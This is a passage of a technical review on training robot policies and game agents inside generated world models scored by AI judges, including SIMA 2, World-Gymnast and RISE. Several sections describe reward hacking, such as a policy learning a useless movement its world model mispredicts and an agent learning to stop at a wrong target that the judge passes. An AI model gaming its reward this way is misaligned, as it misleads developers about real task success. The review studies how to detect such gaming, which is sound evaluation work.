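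The carrying condition catches the jump, which is visible in the video, but not a grasp that should have narrowly missed and is shown succeeding. In that case all the coordinates are consistent, so the check passes. A probe would probably do no better, since the frames are generated from the same activations it reads. The joint decoder in GE-Sim 2.0 has a different weakness. It also receives the commanded actions, so it could output joint angles that are plausible for those commands while the video shows the arm doing something else.

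Only the real environment exposes this kind of error. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games by writing each game's rules as a program and planning inside it. A tool then runs the plan in the program and the real game together, compares the predicted and observed frames after each step before the end of the game, and stops at the first difference. A robot developer could do the same, but every comparison needs a physical trial, so the check would be feasible only for a sample of rollouts.

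### Explicit three-dimensional scenes

A developer can also avoid decoding by building a world with an explicit state from the start. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that captures a physical task, including the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations, and rebuilds it as an interactive simulation. World Labs then varies the objects' arrangement, the clutter, the physics and the camera position to get thousands of versions. The simulation has to store the objects' positions to rearrange them this way, so the carrot check could read those positions as it would in a hand-built simulator.

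Errors can then come from the reconstruction. World Labs notes that an object's shape, weight and friction may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging deform in ways that simple models miss. If the simulated carrot has too much friction, it stays in the gripper when the real one would slip, and the check accurately records a grip that would have failed in reality. For a two-armed box-packing task, World Labs ran the same actions in simulation and in reality and reports that the motion and outcomes closely matched. This is the right test, but the company was presenting its own technology.

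### Worlds made of text

Agents in a terminal, web shop or text adventure receive text, which code can search or compare directly. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, divide world models for such agents into language models that predict the environment's response and programs that compute it.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict the next state and a reward of 1 or 0 from the history and the agent's next action. They trained the models on recorded interactions, mostly 40,000 to 70,000 per environment, and counted a prediction as correct only if both the state and the reward matched the true ones exactly. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 99.9% accuracy on the household game ALFWorld, 98.6% on the science game SciWorld and 79% on the shopping site WebShop. It reached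 71% on TextWorld, where different wordings can describe the same state, and 49% on StableToolBench, a collection of software tools with very open-ended outputs.

They then let other agents act inside the model and replayed the same actions in the real environment, which measures false success directly. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 100% of attempts inside the model and in 69% on replay, so at least 31% of its successes were false. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo's success rate fell from 50% to 37% on replay. In ALFWorld, the two rates were nearly equal on average.

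Li and colleagues had trained these models on GPT-4o's behaviour, and they attribute the poor results of weaker agents to actions unlike GPT-4o's. To fix this, they trained a SciWorld model on four different agents and tested it with four others. Their consistency measure, the success rate on replay divided by the agents' ordinary success rate, rose from 0.83 to 0.91. But this measure leaves out the success rate reported by the model itself, which would determine the rewards of a policy in training. The reported rate rose from 26% to 43% while success on replay stayed at about 33 to 34%, so it went from too low to too high.

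A developer can reduce this freedom by restricting the language model. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), the model receives a written specification of every entity and action. It checks an action's preconditions, updates the entity's state and returns the kind of output the specification prescribes. It never receives the evaluation criteria, so they can't influence its output.

Code can also check the predicted text itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) evaluates a world model with small programs that test, for example, whether an invalid command produces the proper error. Its developers run each program on the true response and on several models' predictions, and keep only cases in which the program's results agree with labels based on a written rubric. This filter removes faulty checks, but also any case in which the program was right and the rubric label was wrong.

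### Worlds made of code

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, replace prediction with execution. Their system, WildAWM, uses a coding agent to build a simulated person's computer, with websites, messaging services, databases and files that accumulate over several days. The agent in training acts on this real software, so no model has to predict what a click does. Each task has a verifier that receives the initial state $W_0$, the final state $W$ and the agent's answer $a$, and applies $N$ yes-or-no tests $v_i$:

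$$V(W_0, W, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} v_i(W_0, W, a).$$

The product of the test results is 1 only if every test passes. In one task, the agent has to pick a surge protector for a display wall. Two items have the same listed specifications, and only the photographs show which one has a white body and a display panel. The agent must compare pictures, but the verifier only looks up which item is in the shopping cart's database.

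A language model writes these verifiers too, and it makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues run six attempts at every task and require three judges to agree on all six: the verifier, a language model that reads the record, and an agent that inspects the files. Disagreements led to an average of about one revision per task. The verifier must also return 0 on the untouched initial state, as in the start condition of the carrot check. A small model that learned from demonstrations on fully filtered tasks solved 21.6% of a held-out set of WildAWM tasks. It solved 3.8% when the training tasks were filtered without the agreement requirement, and 3.1% when they were filtered without the initial-state test.

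The finished verifiers matched the majority verdict of stronger AI judges on 95 of 100 randomly chosen attempts. The tasks had already been filtered for agreement with similar judges, so unfiltered verifiers would probably match less often. Training on the verifiers' rewards, after imitation of 100 demonstrations, raised a 35-billion-parameter model's average score on eight outside benchmarks from 42.8 to 53.4, so the skills carried over to computers that WildAWM did not build.

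### Human labels

People can score any task they can understand from a video, even when no state readout is accurate enough. But like any judge working from video, they miss simulator errors that leave no visible trace.

Extra raters help when their mistakes are independent. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time, the majority verdict is right 94% of the time. But if the gripper hides the contact point from the camera, all five may guess wrong. Raters may also disagree because "open the drawer" doesn't say how far, so they apply different standards. A majority vote settles that disagreement without making the standard clearer.

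One of Luo and colleagues' training runs used 5,040 attempts. Collecting five human ratings per attempt, at a minute per rating, would take 420 hours of work, and the raters would have to keep pace with the training.

For GE-Sim 2.0, people instead labelled recordings to train a judge, marking the frame where the task succeeded in each one. Every later frame also counts as a success, so the labels can't represent a towel that falls open again after folding. A vision-language model trained on these labels matched human annotations on 87% of real videos and 79% of generated ones. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B, without this training, matched them on 58% and 60%. The trained judge's agreement varied widely between tasks, and for towel folding it was only 60% on real videos and 65% on generated ones.

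The developers then ran a policy in the world model, kept the rollouts that this judge scored above a threshold, and added them to the policy's original training data. On the physical robot, average success over three tasks rose from 42% to 57%. If each task had 20 trials, as in their other tests, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points. They also did not test a policy trained on unfiltered rollouts, so the gain could come from the extra data rather than the judge's selection.

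## SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds with Gemini as the judge

Programmed checks cover only the tasks they were written for, so the SIMA Team used Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, to score tasks when training in unfamiliar environments. *SIMA 2* describes the aim as a universal reward function that can score any task described in words. The team tried this first in an ordinary video game and then in Genie 3, where learned models generated both the footage and the reward.

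### One round of self-improvement

SIMA 2 is itself a Gemini model. The team fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version, on recorded gameplay and then trained it with programmed rewards in a fixed set of environments. Self-improvement begins after that, in environments where the agent has never trained.

A second Gemini model, the task setter, proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from its current position. It runs alongside the game, so it can change the instruction as the agent plays. After SIMA 2's attempt, a separate Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as success. The scored attempt goes into a bank of experience. The next version of the agent trains on that bank and then starts the next round. According to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* announcement, the agent can improve this way on tasks it used to fail, without any human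 demonstrations of those tasks.

*SIMA 2* doesn't specify how training uses the score. The team might keep only attempts that score 50 or more, so that a 51 and a 95 count the same, or it might give higher-scoring attempts more weight. The choice affects how strongly training pushes the agent towards whatever the judge scores highest.

The scores can also go back to the task setter, which then assigns more practice in weak skills. If the judge wrongly passes a failed attempt at crafting an axe, the agent both trains on the failure and is less likely to be assigned more crafting.

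### What the preference pairs calibrate

The rubric in the judge's prompt covers several aspects of an attempt, including task completion and directedness (avoiding unnecessary actions). The team chose the prompt by comparing its scores with human preferences on a small set of attempts. For each pair, people had picked the attempt that carried out the instruction more successfully, and a good prompt gives that attempt the higher score.

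Such pairs test only the order of the scores. Scores of 45 and 30 rank two attempts the same way as scores of 90 and 60, but with a success threshold of 50, both attempts fail in the first case and both succeed in the second. Checking the threshold requires clips that people have labeled as successes or failures. The team also collected such labels, but it does not report the judge's hit rate or false-alarm rate.

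A single score also combines whether the agent completed the task with how directly it moved. An agent that wanders before finding the right object might score about the same as one that walks straight to the wrong object. The average score can then rise because the agent wastes fewer movements, even if it completes no more tasks.

The human judgments the team describes were of recorded gameplay. A rubric tuned on this footage may be less accurate for ranking Genie 3 clips, just as other judges have agreed less with true outcomes on generated video.

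### ASKA

ASKA is a Viking survival game in which the player gathers materials, builds a village and assigns work to the villagers. The team kept it out of all earlier training, so its menus and objects were new to SIMA 2, although the agent had practised gathering, crafting and building in other games.

The first experiment left out the task setter and used a fixed list of tasks, such as "Gather the berries", "Extinguish the campfire" and "Open the workshop hut menu". At the start, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in ASKA.

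All these scores, including the human ones, came from the same kind of Gemini judge that supplied the training signal. The comparison with people is especially weak because the agent had trained on the rubric for several rounds, whereas a person who stops to look around loses points for directedness. The agent can also pass the threshold on a task without always completing it. If a task's score is an average over attempts, half at 90 and half at 12 would give 51.

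The team had already written programmed checks for tasks in ASKA and used them to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor. On 25 of these tasks, people who had never played ASKA succeeded about 32% of the time. Running the agent on these checks before and after self-improvement would have shown how much of the gain in Gemini's scores was real, but *SIMA 2* reports progress on the fixed tasks only in Gemini's scores.

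The second ASKA experiment includes a check that doesn't depend on the judge. This time the task setter chose the tasks, and its prompt asked for skills that advance the game. The agent had trouble with ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from the menus in its training games, so the task setter concentrated on it until the agent could use it. People then instructed the finished agent through the technology tree, the sequence of items and buildings a player needs before the first villager can arrive. The self-improved agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within the hour allowed.

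This result is much stronger evidence, because building a shelter in ASKA requires the right materials and menu choices, and the game's code enforces both. An agent that had learned only to make videos that Gemini scores highly would get stuck when it was missing a log. Gemini's scores were therefore accurate enough, for at least some of these skills, to make the agent better at the game.

The test doesn't isolate the judge's contribution, though. The original agent had never trained in ASKA, so the comparison also reflects hours of practice there, regardless of how the attempts were scored. People also chose the instructions during the test, and someone who knows which requests an agent handles well can improve its results by choosing those.

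### Urban worlds for training, natural worlds for testing

SIMA 2 had trained only in research environments and video games, but it could already walk to landmarks in photorealistic Genie 3 scenes. For the self-improvement trial, the team used urban Genie 3 worlds and tasks for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store or reaching a red mushroom in a natural setting. The agent attempted the urban tasks, the Gemini judge scored the videos, and the agent trained on the scored attempts.

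Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The self-improved agent also outscored the original on most of the natural tasks, which it had not practised. The team calls this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model.

How many more tasks the agent completes with a 25-point gain depends on the rubric. If completed attempts score 80 on average and uncompleted ones 20, the gain means about 42 more successes per 100 attempts. If the whole gain came from directedness, the agent might complete no more tasks than before.

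In ASKA, the game itself could be used to check the judge's verdicts, but the Genie 3 trial had no such check. *SIMA 2* lists the environments evaluated with stored state, programmed rules and human raters, and Genie 3 is not among them. The reported scores therefore appear to come from the same judge whose scores were used to train the agent. The appendices include no human verification of the Genie 3 attempts and no error rate for the judge on Genie 3 frames.

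Testing in natural worlds rules out the explanation that the agent memorised particular streets and shops. But a habit that raises scores without completing the task can carry over from a city to a forest just as a skill can. For example, the agent might learn to stop in front of anything roughly the right colour and hold the view steady, and the judge for the natural worlds would presumably reward that too.

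The agent and the judge are also both based on Gemini, so they may misread the same scenes. If SIMA 2 mistakes a red flower for a mushroom and walks to it, Gemini is probably more likely than an unrelated judge to make the same mistake.

SIMA 2 probably did get better at navigating Genie 3 worlds, but the size of the improvement is unknown. Reaching a visible object involves little of the contact detail that judges misread in robot footage, so Gemini was probably more reliable here. SIMA 2 also learned real skills with the same method in another unfamiliar environment, as the technology-tree result shows.

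### How the judge's score can hide wrong behaviour

An invented example shows why the judge's score alone isn't conclusive. Suppose 20% of the first agent's attempts reach the lollipop, 10% stop at a jar of red sweets, and 70% fail in other ways. The judge passes 70% of the attempts that reach the lollipop, 70% of those that stop at the jar, and 5% of the rest. In each round, the new agent learns to reproduce exactly the mix of attempts that passed.

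| | Reaches the lollipop | Stops at the wrong jar | Fails otherwise | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| After one round | 57% | 29% | 14% | 61% |
| After two rounds | 66% | 33% | 1% | 69% |

The agent's true success rate has more than tripled, but it has also learned to go to the wrong jar, which it now does in a third of its attempts. More rounds won't help, because the judge passes successful attempts and wrong-jar attempts equally often, and almost no other behaviour is left to remove.

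Now suppose the judge passes only 35% of the wrong-jar attempts. After two rounds, the agent reaches the lollipop in 88% of attempts and stops at the wrong jar in 11%. The judge's pass rate is 65%, slightly lower than before even though the agent is much better, so someone comparing only the pass rates would pick the worse agent.

### Separating learning from pleasing the judge

The most direct experiment is to have people rate the natural-world attempts of the original and self-improved agents. Both agents would attempt the same tasks from the same starting images, and people would mark each video as a success or failure without knowing which agent made it. If the self-improved agent succeeds more often by these ratings, it has become better at the tasks, and the size of the increase shows how much of the gain in Gemini's scores is real. If only Gemini's scores rise, the agent has learned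 behaviours that Gemini wrongly counts as success. The clips that Gemini marks as successes and people mark as failures would show which behaviours these are.

With 100 attempts per agent, a rise in success from 40% to 65% would be 3.7 times its standard error. At the team's usual five ratings per video and one minute per rating, the test would take only about 17 hours of work.

A second training run would show how much of the agent's improvement came from the judge's scores rather than from practice. It would use the same attempts but shuffle the scores among them, so the agent would get the same amount of experience but no information about which attempts were good. If this agent improved as much as the one trained on the original scores, the judge's scores contributed little.

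Human ratings can't establish whether the skill works outside Genie 3. For most robot tasks, a developer can repeat the same actions on a physical arm, but no real candy store corresponds to the generated one. The layout may also not be settled before the agent looks. If the prompt for a forest mentions a red mushroom, Genie 3 might draw one wherever the agent turns, and the agent would never have to learn to search. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, reporting on a talk by Google at a game developers' conference, also says that scenes stay consistent for around a minute, so a long search could end in a scene that has changed.

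Testing for this requires an environment with a fixed layout where code can measure the agent's distance from the target, such as a photorealistic town built in a game engine. If an agent trained in Genie 3 found targets there more often than the original agent, it would have learned something that doesn't depend on Genie 3 or on Gemini's scores.

### Genie 4

Genie 4 makes the same kind of training possible in worlds that stay consistent for longer. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind names agents such as SIMA as candidates for training in these worlds, but it doesn't describe a finished experiment. The Gemini model that checks each step in the simulated frames is the closest thing to a reward. If developers trained agents on its judgments, an agent could receive a reward after each step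 instead of one score for the whole video.

Longer sessions may also be harder for a Gemini judge. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the appearance of objects in Genie 4 can drift, especially in longer sessions or after several edits to the scene. If the red mushroom turns brown while the agent walks towards it, a judge that compares the last frame with the instruction will fail an attempt that went to the right place. According to The Free Press Journal, Genie 4's visuals are built on Gemini Omni, another model in the Gemini family. The world, the agent and the judge could therefore all derive from Gemini, which makes a check from outside that family more valuable.

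## Robot policies trained on judged video and tested on hardware

SIMA 2's generated worlds have no real counterpart, but developers can use a physical arm to test a robot policy trained on generated video. They can then see whether the arm puts a carrot on a plate, for example, without relying on the video model's prediction or the judge's score. Mei and colleagues call hardware evaluation the gold standard for robot policies, though it is expensive. It is also useful for policies trained on a judge's verdicts because tricks that work only on the video model or the judge fail on the arm.

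### World-Gymnast's training loop

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on judged video and compared it on a real arm with policies trained in three other ways. They started from a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations with the small WidowX arm. They gave it an output layer that assigns a probability to each action, because their training method needs those probabilities. Their world model was a version of WorldGym with about 600 million parameters.

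Each training task has a starting image and an instruction. The policy proposes five actions at a time and WorldGym generates the frames that follow, for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o then receives every third frame, about 14 in total, along with the instruction and a two-line rubric that assigns 1 if the robot completed the instruction and 0 if it did not. It writes two or three sentences of reasoning and then a score, which is the reward for the whole rollout.

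The prompt also includes a note that the video "may contain some artifacts due to the video model capacity". The note might keep the judge from failing a good placement because the plate flickers, but it could also lead the judge to accept a video in which the carrot blurs and reappears on the plate. Sharma and colleagues don't compare GPT-4o's verdicts with and without the note, so its net effect is unknown.

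### How GRPO uses eight verdicts

GRPO scores each rollout against others from the same starting point. The policy makes $K = 8$ attempts at one task, which differ because it samples its actions at random. If attempt $k$ receives reward $r_k$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} r_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(r_k - \mu)^2},$$

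where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose GPT-4o passes two of the eight. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are $0.75^2$ for each success and $0.25^2$ for each failure, which add up to 1.5, so $\sigma = \sqrt{1.5/7} = 0.46$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.46 = +1.62$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.46 = -0.54$, so the eight advantages add up to zero.

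| Attempts passed, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Every action in a rollout gets the rollout's advantage, including the good moves in an attempt that failed at the last moment. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Within one update, training gives no further credit for changing an action's probability once it has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%. This keeps one group of verdicts from changing the policy too much.

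GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. In the first and last rows, all eight rewards equal their mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Eight failures may include a near miss and a wild swing, but both get a reward of 0, so GRPO can't favor the near miss. Sharma and colleagues drop such groups and sample others. If a policy succeeds in 5% of attempts and the judge makes no mistakes, 66% of groups contain eight failures.

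False alarms make some of these empty groups misleading. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the judge passes at least one attempt in 57% of the groups that contain only failures. When it passes exactly one, that failed attempt gets an advantage of +2.47, the largest in the table, and the filter keeps the group because its rewards now differ. Random false alarms average out over many groups, but the policy learns any kind of failure that the judge tends to pass.

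### Four tasks on a real arm

Sharma and colleagues tested the policies on AutoEval, a public platform where WidowX arms run trials automatically and a separate policy resets the scene after each one. Each policy made 50 attempts per task. AutoEval's scoring can also be wrong, but it was not used in training, and it is based on attempts with a real drawer.

They compared their policy with three others. The first is the starting policy, which had only supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The second is the starting policy fine-tuned further on an equal mixture of real demonstrations and its own WorldGym rollouts that a VLM judged successful. They ran it in WorldGym for as many steps as the reinforcement learning had used to collect those rollouts. The third is a policy trained with reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a physics simulator with digital copies of the Bridge set-up.

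| Task (real success, % ± standard error) | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on judge-filtered rollouts | RL in SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 34 ± 7 | 58 ± 4 |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6 | 60 ± 8 | 74 ± 5 | 62 ± 6 |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 ± 4 | 10 ± 3 | 32 ± 10 | 72 ± 10 |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 ± 4 | 17 ± 17 | 40 ± 10 | 78 ± 2 |

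World-Gymnast's headline claim of an 18-fold improvement over supervised fine-tuning comes from the blue-sink result, where the baseline succeeded in about two of 50 attempts. Four successes would have halved the ratio, but chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 4% to 72%. The evidence is much weaker for the drawer tasks, where World-Gymnast showed no gain on closing and led by 1.7 standard errors on opening.

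The filtered fine-tuning used the same world model and kind of verdict as World-Gymnast, but averaged 29%, no better than the starting policy. Part of World-Gymnast's gain must come from how it uses the verdicts. Filtering discards failures and keeps attempts that the starting policy could already make, while GRPO makes failed behaviour less likely and draws new attempts from each improved policy. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that filtered fine-tuning suffers more from hallucinated video and wrong verdicts.

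The policy trained in SIMPLER did better at closing the drawer, 74% to 62%, though the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. The two policies were trained with different rewards as well as in different simulators. The starting policy completed so few tasks in SIMPLER that the groups of rollouts were nearly all failures, and training on a binary reward stalled. Sharma and colleagues switched to partial rewards, giving 0.1 at each step for each of five conditions about grasping and lifting the object and 1 for success, and summed these over all steps to get the rollout's reward.

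The summed reward may favor holding the eggplant over placing it. If the attempt ends at success, a robot that grasps the eggplant and holds it up for 20 steps can collect $20 \times 0.5 = 10$, while one that carries it for five steps and places it collects at most $5 \times 0.5 + 1 = 3.5$. If a finished task instead keeps earning 1 per step, finishing early gives the higher total. SIMPLER did best on closing a drawer, where its reward was probably closest to plain success or failure because the task needs no lifting. This was also the only task that the starting policy often completed in SIMPLER. A better-designed reward might have narrowed SIMPLER's gap on the eggplant tasks.

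Sharma and colleagues trained the policy further in WorldGym, starting from the first images of the test scenes. This raised its success at closing the drawer on the real arm from 62% to 100%, though it generally got worse at the other tasks. In another run, they first fine-tuned WorldGym on about 100 real trajectories per task, and the policy reached 95% on the same hardware task. They tested other variants, trained with added distractor objects or new instructions, only inside WorldGym with a VLM as judge. These variants scored 78% to 81%, against 74% for the standard version, but the scores are weak evidence of performance on the real arm because training had optimised for the same kind of verdict.

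### Near misses and a second round in World-VLA-Loop

Liu and colleagues take GRPO's binary reward from the head they trained on the video model's latents, not from an outside judge, so the latents must distinguish near misses from successes. They therefore added near-miss trajectories, in which the gripper ends up slightly out of place, to the video model's training data. In simulation, they produced some of these by shifting the object positions that a scripted controller aimed for. On a real-robot task, the generated outcome matched the true one in 90% of clips with this data and 54% without it. A world model trained without the data would reward near misses about as often as successful grasps.

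Liu and colleagues report real-world gains of 36.7% and 26.6% on two tasks, measured in percentage points. The success rate for placing a cup on a plate rose from 13.3% (4 of 30 attempts) to 50.0% (15 of 30), and the rate for pushing a cube into a dustpan rose from 26.7% (8 of 30) to 53.3% (16 of 30). With so few attempts, the 95% intervals for these gains are wide, at about 15 to 58 points for the cup and 3 to 51 points for the cube.

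These are the figures after two rounds. After the first, the rates were 36.7% for the cup and 40.0% for the cube. Liu and colleagues then ran the improved policy on the arm, added its successes and near misses to the data, and retrained the world model and its reward head. They trained the second policy from the original fine-tuned version, so its further gain doesn't come from training the first policy for longer.

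In the first round the policy also learned to make a useless movement on the cube task. It tended to move in front of the cube, because the first world model predicted the effect of doing so poorly. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but since they trace it to wrong predictions, it is mainly model exploitation by the definitions used here. Success on the task still rose from 8 to 12 in 30, which shows that a policy can exploit its world model and improve on hardware at the same time. Finding the fault required watching what the arm did, because the success rate alone would not have revealed it.

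### Graded scores in World-Env

A binary reward is uninformative when all attempts fail, so some developers train a judge that gives graded scores. *World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the vision-language model LLaVA frozen and trains a small head on top of it. At each step of a rollout, the head outputs the probability that the robot has completed the task by then. The rollout ends as soon as this probability passes 0.5. The reward is the probability at the rollout's last step, whether or not it passed 0.5.

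They don't use GRPO's scaling. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven:

$$A_n = R_n - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq n} R_j .$$

Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean score of the others in its group. If seven of eight failed attempts score 0.05 and one scores 0.40, the higher-scoring attempt gets $0.40 - 0.05 = +0.35$ and each of the others gets $0.05 - 0.10 = -0.05$, so the policy can learn something from the group. GRPO would have rescaled these to +2.47 and −0.35, the same values it would give if one attempt had succeeded and seven had failed.

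Xiao and colleagues describe the graded score as a measure of progress, but they trained the head on yes-or-no labels, so a score of 0.40 more likely reflects uncertainty about the outcome. The highest-scoring failure might be a useful near miss, or just the one that looks most like success from the camera's angle.

The same output also ends the episode, so each check is another chance for a false success. If the head's output wrongly exceeded 0.5 in 1% of checks on a failing attempt, independently each time, 40 checks would produce a false success 33% of the time. In Xiao and colleagues' accuracy test, the head had a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.928. These figures are consistent with a test of 40 clips in which the head identified 13 of 14 successes and mistook 2 of 26 failures for successes.

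On a physical robot, success rose on all four tasks: from 20% to 30% on clearing a table, and from 30% to 50%, 30% to 40% and 20% to 50% on putting three different toys in a cabinet. The rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten attempts per task. If so, the average gain of 17.5 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 38. The head might also have helped by stopping the arm in time. On LIBERO, the starting policy's success fell from 74.9% to 63.1% when it had to keep going until the step limit, because it disturbed objects it had already placed.

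WMPO, a 2025 method by Zhu and colleagues, also uses a trained judge. According to Liu and colleagues, its reward model is a video encoder with a linear layer on top. Sharma and colleagues call WMPO the work most similar to theirs.

### Scoring part of an attempt in RISE

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, avoid the end of the task altogether, because generated video tends to fall apart before a long task is finished. From a recorded state, the policy proposes a block of $H$ actions and the world model generates what follows. A value model $V$ then estimates how far the task has progressed in each frame. The advantage of the block is

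$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat{o}_{t+k}) - V(o_t).$$

If the current frame has a value of 0.40 and the generated frames average 0.46, the advantage is +0.06. If the gripper drops the brick and the generated frames average 0.31, the advantage is −0.09. RISE chains at most two blocks before returning to recorded states.

The policy then learns to reproduce each block of actions, with the block's binned advantage as an extra input. Bad blocks are examples of how to act badly, and the developer sets the input to the best bin when collecting new attempts. If the judge overrates a bad block, the policy learns it as an example of acting well.

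The value model learns from two signals. The first is elapsed time, so frame 50 of a 200-frame demonstration has a target of 0.25. This gives every frame a score but, as Yang and colleagues point out, detects failures poorly. The second is temporal-difference learning, which moves each frame's value towards that of the next frame. Successful episodes end with +1 and failed ones with −1, so the values of the frames before a failure also fall.

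On a two-armed robot, the starting VLA sorted bricks from a moving belt in 35% of attempts, packed a backpack in 30% and closed a box in 35%. RISE raised these rates to 85%, 85% and 95%. RECAP, which learns from recorded data with advantages but without a world model, reached 50%, 40% and 60%.

Yang and colleagues also changed how they trained the value model, kept the rest of the method the same, and tested the resulting policies on the robot in the brick task. The full method scored 70% on that task in this set of runs.

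| Training on the brick task | Bricks picked and placed | Sorted correctly | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full value model | 98.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Value model without the elapsed-time signal | 95.0% | 86.8% | 50% |
| Value model without temporal-difference learning | 98.8% | 72.2% | 35% |
| No practice in the world model | 80.0% | 76.6% | 35% |

The policy in the third row handled the bricks as well as the best one but put more than a quarter of them in the wrong bin, and it completed the task no more often than a policy that had not been trained in the world model. A value model trained only on elapsed time may well count any placement as progress, whatever the brick's colour. Each row appears to cover about 20 attempts, judging by the counts, so a gap of 35 points is fairly reliable but one of 20 points isn't. The value model also labels recorded rollouts in an earlier stage of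 training, so the effect might not come entirely from the generated video.

### Rewards for matching a prediction in WAM-RL

In *WAM-RL*, Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026) train a policy that first generates a video of the near future and then translates it into actions. They execute the actions and reward the policy for how closely the resulting frames match the generated ones. A hallucinated grasp therefore earns a low reward if the real frames show a miss. But the reward doesn't measure task success. If the generated video shows the carrot being put beside the plate instead of on it, and the robot does exactly that, the policy earns the full reward. Task success instead determines which attempts are used to retrain the video model.

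The method was tested only in simulators. Success rose from 68% to 82% on LIBERO-Object and from 19% to 22% on a plant-watering task in RLBench. Of four similarity measures also tried on the plant task, movement between frames best separated successes from failures, but training on it left success at 19%. Pixel difference separated them less well, yet training on it raised success to 21%. If each figure comes from about 100 attempts, a two-point gap is well within chance, and the result mostly suggests that none of these rewards helped much on that task.

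| System | Source of the reward | Test | Average success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-Gymnast | GPT-4o, 0 or 1 per rollout | Real arm, 4 tasks | 28.5% → 67.5% |
| World-VLA-Loop | Head on the video model's latents, 0 or 1 | Real arm, 2 tasks | 20.0% → 51.7% |
| World-Env | Trained head on a frozen VLM, 0 to 1 | Real arm, 4 tasks | 25.0% → 42.5% |
| RISE | Value model, per block of actions | Real two-armed robot, 3 tasks | 33.3% → 88.3% |
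| WAM-RL | Match between generated and executed frames | Simulators, 2 benchmarks | 68% → 82%; 19% → 22% |

The rows don't rank the rewards, because the robots, tasks, starting policies and video models all differ.

### Changing only the judge

A gain on hardware shows that the rewards, on the whole, pushed the policy towards behaviour that works. If most of them had gone to artefacts that only the video model produces, success on the real arm would not have risen. This is a substantial result for GPT-4o, the judge in World-Gymnast, because judges often misread generated footage.

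The gain in success rate doesn't show how accurate the judge was, because a poor judge could also have produced it if its mistakes were spread evenly over all kinds of failure. None of the four hardware studies trained a policy on shuffled verdicts, which would have shown how much of the gain came from practice alone. The success rate also doesn't show which failures remain. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, a flawed reward raised success but also made the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

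Isolating the judge's effect requires training two policies in the same world model with the same algorithm but different rewards. RISE comes closest to this on hardware, by changing how its value model was trained. In simulation, Liu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues each replaced their trained reward with an ordinary VLM's verdicts, and they got different results.

Liu and colleagues got slightly worse results when they replaced their own reward head with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. Success on two LIBERO tasks rose from 73.9% to 97.9% and 91.9% with the head, and to 93.9% and 88.0% with Qwen. On generated clips of what appears to be the second task, a Qwen judge of the same size had matched the true outcome only 58% of the time, compared with 90% for the head. A weak judge therefore still produced most of the improvement, as the theory of random verdict errors would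 predict. The Qwen run presumably also kept the video model that had been trained alongside the reward head, and so retained some of the head's benefit.

Xiao and colleagues found a larger effect. Average success across four LIBERO suites was 79.6% with their trained head and 71.2% with an untuned VLM answering yes or no. The VLM result was lower than the policy's 74.9% before any reinforcement learning. In a world model trained only on successful demonstrations, the averages were 65.9% with the trained head and 64.8% with the VLM. The better judge therefore helped by about eight points when the world model's training data included failures and by about one point when it didn't. A more accurate judge can't help much if the generated video doesn't show the failure. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training the judge, because the trained head gives graded scores and the VLM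 gives only 0 or 1.

Such a comparison on a robot arm would take far more attempts than these studies made. At success rates around 50%, reliably detecting Xiao and colleagues' 8.5-point difference takes about 550 attempts per policy, and detecting Liu and colleagues' four-point difference takes about 2,450. Fifty attempts per policy would reliably detect only differences of 28 points or more.

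## Defences against false success in generated video

Some false successes can be spotted in the footage. For example, a carrot moves before the robot's fingers reach it, or the picture glitches and the carrot is suddenly on the plate. A judge with the right instructions can catch such clips. When a false success looks ordinary, developers have to change the video model or the training method instead.

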